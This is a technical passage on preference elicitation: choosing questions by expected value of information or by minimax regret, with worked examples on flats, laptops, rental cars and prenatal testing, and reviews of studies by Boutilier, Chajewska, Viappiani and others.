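The best-known test of these ideas concerns pregnant women deciding whether to have the foetus tested for Down's syndrome. Their options included chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, which can both cause a miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate and gives an earlier result, but the risk is higher. A woman who gets a positive result then has to decide whether to end the pregnancy.

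The best plan for prenatal testing depends heavily on how a woman feels about having a child with Down's syndrome and about losing a pregnancy. Despite such differences between patients, doctors had often used a single "universal" utility function for everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35.

Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, examined how many different plans would be best for women with different preferences. They had complete utility functions from 55 women, on a scale from 0 for the woman's own death to 1 for a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which she knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. Their model had 22 outcomes and 18 possible *strategies*, complete plans such as "have amniocentesis, and end the pregnancy if the result is positive". They ran it for women of four ages, and at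 each age the same four strategies were the only ones that were best for any of the women.

The researchers therefore tried to find out which group a new patient belonged to, instead of measuring all her utilities. They judged how similar two women were by how much utility each would lose, on average, if she followed the strategy that was best for the other. Two women could feel very differently about some outcomes and still count as identical if the same strategy was best for both. Comparing their utilities outcome by outcome would have given a rare outcome as much importance as a common one.

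A program then built a tree of yes-or-no questions, choosing each one to reduce entropy about the woman's group. Sorting the women in the data took at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old, compared with 22 numbers for a full assessment. The questions were also easier, since they were all comparisons or bound queries. However, the method did not estimate how much a particular woman might lose if the tree put her in the wrong group.

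Chajewska, Koller and Parr supplied that estimate two years later by replacing groups with a probability distribution and entropy with EVOI. Their program begins each round by finding the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution. It then estimates how much the woman would lose, on average, if it recommended that strategy now. It does this by drawing many utility functions at random from the distribution, finding the best strategy for each, and averaging how far the recommended strategy falls short. This expected loss equals the value of perfect information, so it limits how much further questions could help. If it is below a chosen threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest EVOI, updates the distribution and starts again.

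The program asks only bound queries, which ask whether the utility of a given outcome is above some number s. Since s could be any number between 0 and 1, the program can't calculate EVOI for every possible value. Chajewska, Koller and Parr proved that the best value of s is always an *intersection point*, where two strategies have the same expected utility, so the program only has to consider those points.

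The four flats can show why. Imagine the adviser wants to ask whether the weight on cheapness is above some threshold. For any given w₁, the other two weights average (1 − w₁)/2 each under the uniform prior, which gives

EU(A) = 0.4 + 0.5w₁
EU(B) = 0.7 − 0.4w₁

These two straight lines cross at w₁ = 1/3. A is the better recommendation above that point, and B is better below it. If the adviser sets the threshold at 0.293, a tenant with a weight of 0.31 on cheapness says yes and gets A, although B would be better on average for tenants with that weight. Raising the threshold to 1/3 corrects the recommendation for everyone in between and changes it for nobody else. The EVOI rises from 0.088 to 0.089, while the information gain falls from 1 bit to 0.99. The difference is tiny here, but information gain is highest at the threshold that makes the answer hardest to predict, whereas EVOI is highest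 at the threshold where the recommendation ought to change.

The same argument works for strategies, because a strategy's expected utility is a straight-line function of the utility of any one outcome. If N strategies are each best for some value of that utility, the program has to check at most 2N − 1 thresholds. The total number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the decision tree (the diagram of every choice and chance event), but N is never more than the number of nodes in the tree.

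The proof assumes that the average of every other utility is a linear function of the utility being asked about. This is true if a woman's utilities are independent or jointly follow a normal distribution. Answers distort the distribution, so when utilities are correlated, the program uses a normal approximation to choose its questions. It doesn't use that approximation to decide when to stop.

#### What the program achieved

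Chajewska, Koller and Parr used 51 utility functions that researchers had elicited from pregnant women for an earlier study. They tested the program with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four, tested the program on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They did this separately for each age, assuming that a woman's utilities don't depend on her age. They also tried two stopping thresholds, the stricter being an expected loss of 0.02. The ranges in the table show how the averages varied with age.

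| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Fewest questions | 2 | 3 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Worst loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are very short interviews for a model with 108 outcomes. With the looser threshold, the losses were similar to those of the 1998 method, which needed many more questions in this larger model. The program tended to overestimate how much a woman stood to lose, so it was more likely to ask an unnecessary question than to stop too soon.

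The questions should have been fairly easy to answer as well, because most of them were well away from the woman's point of indifference. The first was on average 0.41 away from it. A woman whose utility for some outcome was 0.95, for example, might have to compare it with a gamble offering a 54% chance of the best outcome. The distance fell to 0.21 for the second question and 0.13 for the third, and averaged 0.21 over 20 questions. This is because the program picks its thresholds from the points where the strategies cross, which may be nowhere near the woman's own utility.

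The answers in this test were simulated. The program read each one off the utilities that a woman gave in the original study, so her answers were perfectly consistent with each other, whereas real patients would sometimes contradict themselves. The recommendations were judged against the same utilities, which probably contained errors of their own. Chajewska, Koller and Parr suggest that in practice a short interview might lead to better decisions than a full one, because people make mistakes when they are tired. That is plausible, but testing it would require answers from real patients.

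With data from only 51 women, the researchers couldn't reliably estimate how one utility varies with another, so they treated all of them as independent. The program therefore couldn't use a woman's answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome to estimate her utilities for the others, although her feelings about them are surely related. A larger database might have shortened the interviews further.

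The worst losses are harder to dismiss. A loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance between death and the best possible outcome, and it happened to a woman whose answers had met the program's threshold for stopping safely. That threshold applies to the average loss over everyone who might have given the same answers, so a woman with unusual preferences can lose far more. The prior makes this more likely because it assigns low probability to preferences like hers.

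### Why many programs still use entropy

Many programs choose questions by information gain, even if EVOI measures what an adviser wants, mainly because information gain takes less computation. When answers are accurate, a program can calculate a question's information gain from the probability of each answer alone. To calculate the question's EVOI, the program must also find the best option after each possible answer, which means searching the whole list of options each time.

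That is quick with four flats but slow with a large catalogue. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studies recommender systems that ask users which of several items they prefer. The time to calculate one question's EVOI grows in proportion to the number of items, and the number of possible questions grows faster still. A million items make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to check while a customer waits. Vendrov and colleagues acknowledge that information gain is often easier to compute, but object that often only a small part of the information matters to the recommendation. They keep EVOI and maximise it approximately.

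Information gain also makes more sense if the analyst doesn't yet know what the options are. An adviser who will be sent a new list of flats next week can't yet calculate which trade-offs will separate the best of them, but a good general estimate of the tenant's weights would be useful whichever flats are on the list.

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) deals with a problem of this sort, in which an engineer wants a design that does well on several conflicting objectives and testing each candidate takes an expensive simulation or experiment. The QUIVER program generates candidates as it goes and divides a fixed budget between testing them and asking the engineer about trade-offs. In Burnat's experiments, testing a design uses 5 units of a 500-unit budget, and asking which of two designs the engineer prefers uses 1. Asking how much one objective would have to change to make two designs equally good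 uses 1.15, a figure based on an experiment in which 83 roofing professionals needed only about 15% more time and effort for such questions.

At each step, QUIVER chooses the action with the highest expected benefit per unit of cost. For a test, the benefit is the expected improvement in utility. For a question, it is the expected reduction in the entropy of the weights, which Burnat uses as a proxy for the quality of the decision. He argues that lower uncertainty about the weights makes the program more likely to recommend the right design.

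That is reasonable as a general tendency, but the comparison between tests and questions is flawed because it sets bits against utility, whose unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by ten would leave the engineer's preferences and the entropy of the weights unchanged but make testing look ten times as attractive compared with asking. Burnat accepts that the two quantities differ but defends comparing them on the grounds that both stand in for the same goal. Measuring both benefits in utility would avoid this problem.

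QUIVER's method of choosing questions has the weakness we saw with the flats. It asks about the pair of tested designs on which its sampled weights are most evenly split. Given the four flats and the prior that favours cheapness, it would ask about B and C, where the samples would split 60 to 40, rather than A and B, where they would split 90 to 10.

The experiments don't show whether this does any harm in practice. All the rival methods were simplified versions of QUIVER, and none of them chose questions by EVOI. Burnat himself says that entropy "may not capture all aspects of decision quality". On the easiest benchmark problems, every method found a nearly perfect design, including one that asked no questions. On the hardest, QUIVER's average regret was 2.82, compared with 3.77 for the method that asked no questions and 3.90 for versions that asked only one kind. Burnat describes this as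 a 25% improvement, but it comes from five runs with simulated decision-makers, and QUIVER's results had a standard deviation of 1.4, which is larger than the improvement.

An EVOI version of QUIVER would be a useful comparison and shouldn't be hard to build. QUIVER already keeps 2,048 sampled sets of weights, and its budget limits it to 100 tested designs, so finding the best tested design after each possible answer would take very little computation. However, it would score a question only by how much the answer helps to choose among the designs already tested, when the answer might be more useful for deciding what to test next.

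## Questions that reduce the worst-case loss

EVOI depends on the prior, and a poor prior can hurt people with unusual preferences, as the worst loss in the prenatal-testing experiment suggests. The tenant's adviser has no particular reason to believe the uniform prior we used in that example.

Without a trustworthy prior, the adviser can use W, the set of weights consistent with the tenant's answers so far, to calculate her worst-case loss from choosing each flat.

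### Regret and minimax regret

*Regret* is the utility a person loses by taking one option when another would have been best for her. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes it as the degree to which an action is sub-optimal. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use regret to measure how much utility a person could lose because a program has incomplete information about her preferences.

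The definition has three stages. The *pairwise regret* of x against y is the most that y could be better than x:

R(x, y) = max [u(y) − u(x)], over all w in W

The *maximum regret* of x is its pairwise regret against its most damaging rival:

MR(x) = max R(x, y), over all options y

*Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any available option can guarantee:

MMR = min MR(x), over all options x

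Pairwise regret needs no new machinery. It is the linear program that tests for dominance, with the sign reversed. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, solve one such program for each ordered pair of options. With four flats and no answers yet, we can simply check the three corners of the triangle:

| Recommended flat | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Maximum regret |
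|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the adviser recommends A, the worst case is a tenant who cares only about closeness, for whom B would have been better by 0.6. The entry for B against D is negative because B dominates D.

C has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret is 0.4 and the adviser should recommend C.

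### Why the criterion recommends flat C

This is an odd recommendation, because the better of A and B always beats C by at least 0.1. The adviser recommends C because its middling scores keep it within 0.4 of the best option, while A and B can each be 0.6 behind. This protects the tenant from the largest losses but guarantees her a smaller one, whatever her preferences turn out to be. Under the uniform prior, C would be 0.2 behind on average, twice as far as A or B.

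The adviser could do better than C by tossing a coin between A and B. Their average utility is 0.1 higher than C's for any weights, so the expected loss from the coin toss is at most 0.3. This may not reassure the tenant, since she will live in only one of the flats and could still end up 0.6 worse off than necessary.

A second oddity is that removing an option the adviser was not recommending can change the recommendation. If someone else rents B, A's maximum regret falls to 0.2, because only B could beat A by more than that, while C's stays at 0.4. The adviser should now recommend A instead of C.

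Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour in 1954, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts. It violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that removing an option nobody chose should not affect the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that this violation allows manipulation, because someone can make any option that is best in at least one scenario the minimax-regret choice by adding another option with suitable costs. For example, when only flats A, C and D are on the list, the adviser recommends A, although C is best for a tenant who cares only about closeness. A letting agent who wants to let C could then change the recommendation to C by advertising B.

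The agent couldn't achieve this with a flat that is never strictly better than all the others, because such a flat never determines how much the tenant would lose by taking another one. Removing D, for instance, doesn't change the regret of A, B or C. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is incompatible with the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior version of a product makes people favour the original. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this weaker kind of independence as an axiom for a version of minimax regret.

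Theorists disagree about how much the violation matters. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) accepts the case against minimax regret, at least as a rule for rational choice under complete ignorance. It relies on axioms by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, which lead to rules that depend only on the best and worst consequences of each option. *Econometrics For Decision Making* concludes that the violation is not a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret.

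A rule that satisfies Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms could still leave the tenant with C. One such rule, *maximin*, picks the option with the best worst-case utility. C is always worth at least 0.4 to her, compared with 0.3 for B and 0.2 for A, so maximin also picks C. It still picks C after B is removed, even though A could be better than C by as much as 0.4 and worse by no more than 0.2.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge the objections but give practical reasons for using minimax regret. Upper and lower bounds on someone's utilities are usually much easier to obtain than a sensible prior. Maximum regret is also an upper bound on the expected loss under any prior that fits the answers. Some users want a guarantee, and procurement clients have complained about software that probably found a good deal but couldn't rule out a much better one. They consider the worry that the criterion is too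 pessimistic largely unfounded, because a program can reduce regret quickly by asking questions.

I think that last reason is the one that matters for the flats, but it applies only if the tenant has time to answer questions. C is just a provisional recommendation if she can answer one or two. If she had to sign a lease immediately, C would suit only someone willing to accept a certain loss of at least 0.1 to avoid a possible loss of 0.6.

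### Asking about the recommendation and its strongest rival

Boutilier and colleagues call their method the *current-solution strategy*. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, finds the rival against which that option's regret could be greatest, and asks the person which of the two she prefers. If she prefers the recommended option, its pairwise regret against that rival falls to zero. If she prefers the rival, minimax regret may not fall at once, but her answer usually rules out a good part of W. The program repeats this until minimax regret is acceptably low.

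At the start, the recommended flat is C, and A and B are equally damaging rivals. Suppose the program picks A and asks the tenant to choose between C and A. The difference between them is

u(A) − u(C) = 0.4w₁ − 0.2w₂ + 0.1w₃ = 0.1 + 0.3(w₁ − w₂)

The tenant prefers C to A only if her weight on closeness exceeds her weight on cheapness by more than 1/3. In that case, B is better than both by more than 0.2, so if she chooses C over A, she should rent B and no further questions are needed.

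If she prefers A, closeness can outweigh cheapness by at most 1/3. A is then never worse than C or D, and at most 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 worse than B. Minimax regret falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the recommendation changes to A, and B becomes the rival. The program's second question is therefore "A or B?", and the answer settles the choice.

Under the uniform prior, 22% of tenants would need one question and the other 78% would need two. Starting with "A or B?" would have settled the choice for everyone in one question, but the strategy can't do that because its question always includes the current recommendation. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows how to choose a better pair.

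Another approach is to calculate how much each possible question would reduce minimax regret. Wang and Boutilier tried three versions of this with bound queries. Their simulated users had to decide how much to bid for each of three goods, which gave 27 possible decisions and eight possible outcomes.

The first version assumes each question will get the less helpful answer and picks the one that still reduces regret the most. It would do well on the flats, where "A or B?" guarantees a fall from 0.4 to 0 and "C or A?" guarantees only a fall to 0.2. It did badly in the bidding problem, where every run stalled within five questions because each remaining question had at least one possible answer that would leave minimax regret unchanged. At that point, minimax regret still averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

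Averaging the improvement over the two answers helped, but the program could then get stuck on a question with only one possible answer. For example, if earlier answers show that a utility is at most 0.7, the program might still ask whether it is above 0.7, because a yes would be so informative. The third version avoids this by weighting the improvement from each answer by that answer's probability. It was clearly the best, reducing minimax regret to below 0.1 within 20 questions.

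Those probabilities reintroduce a prior, but the program uses it only to choose questions. A poor prior may therefore lengthen the interview, but it can't invalidate the guarantee. In a test with 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco, the program found the best flight within four questions in every run when it used a rough but reasonable prior. It also worked well with a uniform prior that didn't match the simulated travellers.

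But a question can lower minimax regret without leading to a better choice. Suppose the adviser asks whether the tenant's weight on size is above 0.5, and she says yes. Cheapness and closeness now share less than half of the weight, so the choice between A and B matters less. Minimax regret falls from 0.4 to 0.25, but the recommendation is still C. The answer helps the adviser judge whether it is safe to stop asking questions, but under the uniform prior the question's EVOI is zero.

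### Halving the largest gap

Boutilier and colleagues compared their strategy with a form of full-model elicitation they call *halve largest gap*. The program keeps an upper and a lower bound on every parameter of the utility function. Without considering the options, it picks the parameter with the widest gap between its bounds and asks whether the true value is above the midpoint.

This method comes with a guarantee. Suppose the utility function is a sum of several parts. Take the widest gap in each part and add these gaps together to get m, so that the bounds on any option's total utility are at most m apart. If the program recommends the option with the highest upper bound, no rival can be worth more than that bound, and the recommended option can't be worth more than m below it. Minimax regret is therefore at most m. With n parameters, every n questions reduce m by at least half, so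 the program needs at most

n log₂(m/ε)

questions to bring minimax regret down to ε. For 150 parameters, reducing m to a tenth of its original size takes up to about 500 questions. In some problems the program can't do any better, for example when the utility function is additive, all the gaps are equal and every combination of attributes is available.

In the flats example, we can treat the three weights as the parameters. Each starts between 0 and 1, so the first question might be whether the weight on cheapness is above 0.5, and the second whether the weight on closeness is. If the tenant says no to both, minimax regret is then 0.25. Size has the widest remaining gap, so the next question is whether its weight is above 0.5. Either answer leaves minimax regret at 0.25 and the recommendation at C.

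Gap-halving is a simple case of the *polyhedral methods* that market researchers use to learn what customers value. These methods also track the weights that fit the answers so far, but the set of weights can have any shape with flat sides. The usual approach is to find a centre of the set and look for a question that cuts it roughly in half across its longest axis. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses this approach to study attitudes to financial risk.

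The standard polyhedral method works well in practice, but Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) say in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* that nobody had proved it always converges to the person's true weights. One difficulty is that successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the set of remaining weights long and thin. Their method finds the smallest ball that contains this set. For N attributes, it then asks N − 1 questions whose cuts all pass through the ball's centre at right angles to each other. Each round of questions multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)).

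It follows that the method needs at most 14 questions with three attributes, or 105 with six, to ensure that no two remaining sets of weights are further apart than a tenth of the first ball's diameter. This limit assumes error-free answers. In the experiments, the new method narrowed down the weights about as fast as the old one, so its main advantage for additive utility functions is the proven limit on the number of questions.

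Minimax regret offers no such limit in advance. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) list this as one drawback in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, and add that low regret for one set of options generally implies nothing about regret for another. They wanted weights that would remain useful as the available transplant policies changed. In simulations with six attributes, their algorithm, which learns the full preference model, needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to learn the weights to a given accuracy.

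That comparison required defining regret over every possible balance of the attributes, including balances that no policy could achieve. Minimax regret then depends only on how far the estimated weights could be from the true ones, so reducing it amounts to learning the full model. This helps explain why decision-targeted elicitation needs fewer questions. When the list of options is short or restricted, many differences in weights don't affect the choice, so a program can skip the questions that would reveal them.

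### Finding the worst case among billions of options

Four flats have 12 ordered pairs, but a customer choosing a rental car may have far more options. Boutilier and colleagues model the car with 26 attributes, such as size, manufacturer and safety features, which can be combined in about 62 billion ways. A table of pairwise regrets would have almost 4 × 10²¹ entries.

To make the problem manageable, the utility function is written as a sum of 36 parts, each of which depends on at most five attributes. This is more flexible than an additive function because a part can represent interactions between attributes. In the house-buying model, for instance, a large garden matters less if there is a park nearby.

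If the program knows separate upper and lower bounds on each parameter, it can calculate the pairwise regret of x against y one part at a time. Where the two options differ, it assumes the highest possible value for y and the lowest for x. Where they are the same, the regret is zero. The program then has to solve

minimise M, with M ≥ R(x, y) for every available option y

This has one constraint for each possible rival, which is still far too many to write down. However, most rivals never matter, because some other rival is more damaging. *Constraint generation* finds the important ones as it goes:

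1. Start with a list containing one rival.
2. Find the option x whose maximum regret is smallest against the rivals on the list. Since the list is incomplete, this figure may be lower than the true minimax regret but can't be higher.
3. Search all the available options for the one that is most damaging to x. This gives the true maximum regret of x, which can't be lower than minimax regret.
4. If the two figures match, x is the minimax-regret choice. Otherwise, add the new rival to the list and return to step 2.

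In the flats example, suppose the list of rivals starts with only A. The best recommendation is then A, with a regret of 0. Step 3 finds that B could be better than A by 0.6, so B joins the list. Against A and B, the best recommendation is C, with a regret of 0.4. No flat could be better than C by more than 0.4, so the procedure stops without adding C or D to the list.

Steps 2 and 3 each solve an integer program instead of going through the options one by one. An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, and standard software can often solve one quickly. In the car problem, the procedure needed only 63 of the 62 billion possible constraints and took 15 seconds. In the house problem, it needed seven of 48 million and took half a second. In principle, it might have to add every constraint before stopping, but it never came close to that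 in the experiments.

The program can save more time between questions by starting with the rivals from the previous round, since one answer usually changes the problem only slightly. It can also stop before the two figures match, because together they still show how far off the current recommendation could be.

Some newer methods avoid solving these hard problems while the person waits. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) presents one that picks questions from a pool of solutions to an easier version of the problem, which is fast enough for real-time use.

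### Cars and houses

Boutilier and colleagues tested the current-solution strategy on both problems, with 45 simulated users for each. They drew each user's utility function at random within the initial bounds, and the users answered every question without error. The regret figures in this table are percentages of the highest achievable utility.

| | Car rental | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret at the start | 18% | 40% |
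| Minimax regret later | under 2% after 80 questions | under 5% after about 120 questions |
| Computing time per question | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |

The paper lists 150 utility parameters for the car experiment, but 435 when it first describes the problem. Regret in the car problem was almost zero after 160 questions. The researchers admit that this would be a long interview for someone renting a car, but they think it is reasonable for expensive or important decisions.

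Few customers would wait 83 seconds for each question, but limiting the calculation to five seconds produced questions that were virtually as good. A simpler strategy took only 0.1 seconds and did nearly as well. It finds the option that would be best if all the parameters were at their upper bounds and the option that would be best if they were all at their lower bounds. The next question is then about the parameter in either option with the widest gap between its bounds.

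On smaller random problems, where the computation was feasible, the researchers also calculated the average effect of asking a midpoint question about each parameter. The current-solution strategy reduced regret almost as quickly as this method, which took much longer to compute.

Gap-halving did considerably worse because it doesn't take into account which options are available. In the car problem, for example, no luxury saloon has a four-cylinder engine. There may be a lot of uncertainty about how much a customer would value that combination, so gap-halving may select a question about it, but the answer can't affect which car she should rent. A variant that selects the widest gap among the available cars did much better, which supports this explanation. It still did much worse than the current-solution strategy, presumably because many of the available cars were not serious contenders.

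These results are good evidence for concentrating on the recommendation and its strongest rival, but they don't cover direct comparisons like "C or A?". The program asked bound queries instead. From the parameters that determined the two options' utilities, it chose the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds and asked whether its value was above the midpoint. Boutilier and colleagues expected direct comparisons to work well too, but left the experiment for later. The simulated interviews also began with bounds on every parameter, and the question counts don't include any effort needed to obtain those bounds.

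Direct comparisons may be too difficult when the options are complicated, so Benabbou and Perny avoid them in their work on sequential decisions, where each option is a plan with many possible outcomes. Their program applies gap-halving only to outcomes that the remaining plans could lead to, asking a bound query about the one whose utility is least certain.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, make the questions easier by asking about a few attributes at a time, since people struggle to compare options on more than five or six. They tested this on the car problem and on a database of 186 rental flats. In the car problem, regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions. Asking only for comparisons between small groups of attributes worked well for about the first ten questions, after which bound queries were more effective.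 Reducing regret to zero also required some questions about complete options. Each step took about a second.

All these figures are limits on the worst-case loss, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Wang and Boutilier measured both in their bidding problem. With their best way of choosing questions, the simulated users' actual loss was below 0.1 after five questions, but the program needed nearly 20 to guarantee a loss that small, and by then the actual loss was close to zero.

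## Asking people to choose among the leading options

With the four flats, the current-solution strategy starts with the question "C or A?", although "A or B?" would settle the choice on its own. Both are two-option examples of a *choice query*, in which someone sees a set of options and says which one she prefers. Shopping websites in effect use choice queries when they display a few products and record which one the customer clicks on.

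A page of products serves two purposes, which seem to conflict. The customer might buy something from this page, so the website should show products she will probably like. But she might also keep browsing, and then it would be better to show products whose comparison reveals the most about her, even if she wouldn't want any of them. Viappiani and Boutilier discuss an example with four laptops, scored from 0 to 1 on two attributes:

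| Laptop | Battery life | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 |

Suppose half the customers are video editors, who care only about speed, and half are business travellers, who care only about battery life. Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, compared with 0.525 for the other two. If the website shows these two, editors will pick laptop 2 and travellers laptop 3. The website can then recommend laptop 1 to the editors and laptop 4 to the travellers, each worth 1 to the customers who get it. No other question could work better than this pair, but it would be a poor final offer because every customer would get a laptop worth only 0.6 to her.

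But the website could show laptops 1 and 4 instead. That pair separates editors from travellers just as well, and each customer can buy her ideal laptop straight away. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, as long as people answer without error, there is always a set that is best both as a question and as a recommendation.

### Two ways to value a set

Suppose the adviser shows the tenant a set S of k flats as a recommendation, so that she rents her favourite flat in S and the search is over. With a prior over her weights, the value of S is its *expected utility of selection*:

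EUS(S) = E[max u(x), over x in S]

Without a prior, the adviser can use *setwise regret*, the most the tenant could lose by having to choose from S:

SR(S) = max [max u(y), over all options y − max u(x), over x in S], over all w in W

The tenant picks the flat in S that is best by her own weights, so setwise regret is high only if a single set of weights makes every flat in S a poor choice.

Now suppose the adviser uses S as a question. The tenant picks a flat from S, and the adviser can then recommend any flat on the full list. With a prior, the value of the question is the expected utility of that recommendation:

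EPU(S) = Σₓ P(x) maxᵧ EU(y | x)

Here P(x) is the probability that she picks x. EPU(S) is the question's EVOI plus the expected utility of the adviser's current recommendation, so the question with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI. Without a prior, the adviser can evaluate a question by WR(S), the minimax regret that would remain after the least helpful answer.

For the four flats, with a uniform prior where one is needed, the six possible pairs have these values:

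| Pair | Setwise regret, SR | Regret after the worst answer, WR | Expected utility of her pick, EUS | Expected utility after her answer, EPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.581 | 0.641 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.581 | 0.641 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.569 | 0.595 |
| B and D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| C and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.567 |

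In every column, the best flat is either A or B. A tenant who can choose between them therefore loses nothing, and the adviser learns from her choice which flat she should have.

The best pair leaves out C, the flat the adviser would recommend under minimax regret if limited to one. C is a compromise between suiting a tenant who wants a cheap flat and suiting one who wants a short commute, and two specialised flats cover both possibilities better. Viappiani and Boutilier give a similar example with five options. The best single option has a maximum regret of 0.5, and every pair that includes it has a setwise regret of at least 0.45, but the best pair has a setwise regret of only 0.07. A website that ranks products one by one and displays the top few can therefore show a poor selection, as it would with laptops 2 and 3.

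### Why the best set is also the best question

If answers contain no errors, a set of k options that is best as a recommendation is also a myopically optimal choice query of size k. Viappiani and Boutilier established this for EVOI in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010). Their short summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), combined it with a matching result for regret.

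The proof has two steps. The first is that a set is always at least as good a question as it is a recommendation. After the tenant picks flat x, the adviser can let her have x or recommend something better, so EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S).

The second step turns any question S into a recommendation that is at least as good. For each possible answer to S, the adviser lists the flat to recommend after that answer, which gives a list T(S). When the adviser asks the question, the tenant gets one of these flats, depending on her answer. She could choose that same flat if shown the whole list, or another on it she likes better, so EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S).

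Now let S* be the best set of k options to recommend. For any other set S of that size,

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

The middle inequality holds because T(S) contains at most k options, and no set of that size is a better recommendation than S*. It follows that no choice query of size k is better than S*. The argument for regret is the same with the inequalities reversed:

WR(S) ≥ SR(T(S)) ≥ SR(S*) ≥ WR(S*)

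If we replace S with S*, the two ends of each chain are equal, so everything in between is equal too. Therefore, when the tenant picks an option from the best set, the adviser can't recommend anything better based on her answer. She can take that option and leave, or keep answering questions, and the adviser doesn't need to know in advance which she will do.

The converse is false, because laptops 2 and 3 make an optimal question but a poor recommendation. So a program that looks only for informative questions may well show people options they don't want.

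The second step of the proof works for any question with k possible answers, even if S isn't a set of options, because the adviser can always list the k recommendations that would follow from the answers. So the best comparison between two available options is worth at least as much as any other yes-or-no question, including every bound query. In the example of the flats, asking whether the weight on cheapness is above a threshold has an EVOI of at most 0.089, while asking "A or B?" has an EVOI of 0.1.

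Viappiani and Boutilier draw the narrower conclusion that adding imaginary options to a choice query can't improve on the best set of real ones. This is useful because behavioural researchers often criticise questions about imaginary options, and methods like FITradeoff depend on them.

The theorem covers only the next question, so choosing each question this way may not produce the best series. The result is also weaker if people make mistakes when choosing. Under one common model of such mistakes, the best set to recommend is only close to being the best question.

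### Greedy selection and query iteration

Finding the best set is still a lot of work. A list of 187 flats contains 17,391 pairs and more than a million sets of three. The theorem helps somewhat because EUS depends only on the options in the set, not on the full list, so it is easier to calculate than EPU.

A *greedy algorithm* avoids checking every set. It starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds the option that increases EUS the most until the set has k options. With the flats, it starts with A or B, which are tied, and then adds the other.

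This works reasonably well because EUS is *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding an option to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If the tenant's weights are fixed, a new flat helps only if it is better for her than her favourite in the set, and her favourite in the larger set is at least as good as her favourite in the small one.

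Because of diminishing returns, the greedy set is guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the highest possible EUS for pairs, and at least 63% for any k. Suppose the best set of k options is worth more than the current set by some gap. Adding all k of its options to the current set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it by itself. The greedy algorithm adds an option at least as good as that one. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is 25% for pairs and less than 37% for any k.

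This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the percentages include the utility the person would get without answering anything. For the flats, it guarantees only 75% of 0.667, or 0.5, but A alone is already worth 0.567. If we apply the same reasoning only to the second option, we get the more useful guarantee that a greedy pair has at least half the EVOI of the best pair.

The greedy algorithm does not always find the best set. In the laptop example, it first picks one of the two compromises, say laptop 2, and then adds laptop 4. That pair has an EUS of 0.8, compared with 1 for laptops 1 and 4.

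*Query iteration* can repair this by repeating the replacement step from the proof, which turns S into T(S), until the set stops improving. Editors choose laptop 2 over laptop 4, and the best recommendation for them is laptop 1. Travellers choose laptop 4, which is already the best one for them, so the new set is laptops 1 and 4. The regret version also improves the current-solution strategy's first question about the flats. The adviser should recommend B if the tenant prefers C to A, and A if she prefers A, so one step turns "C or A?" into "A or B?".

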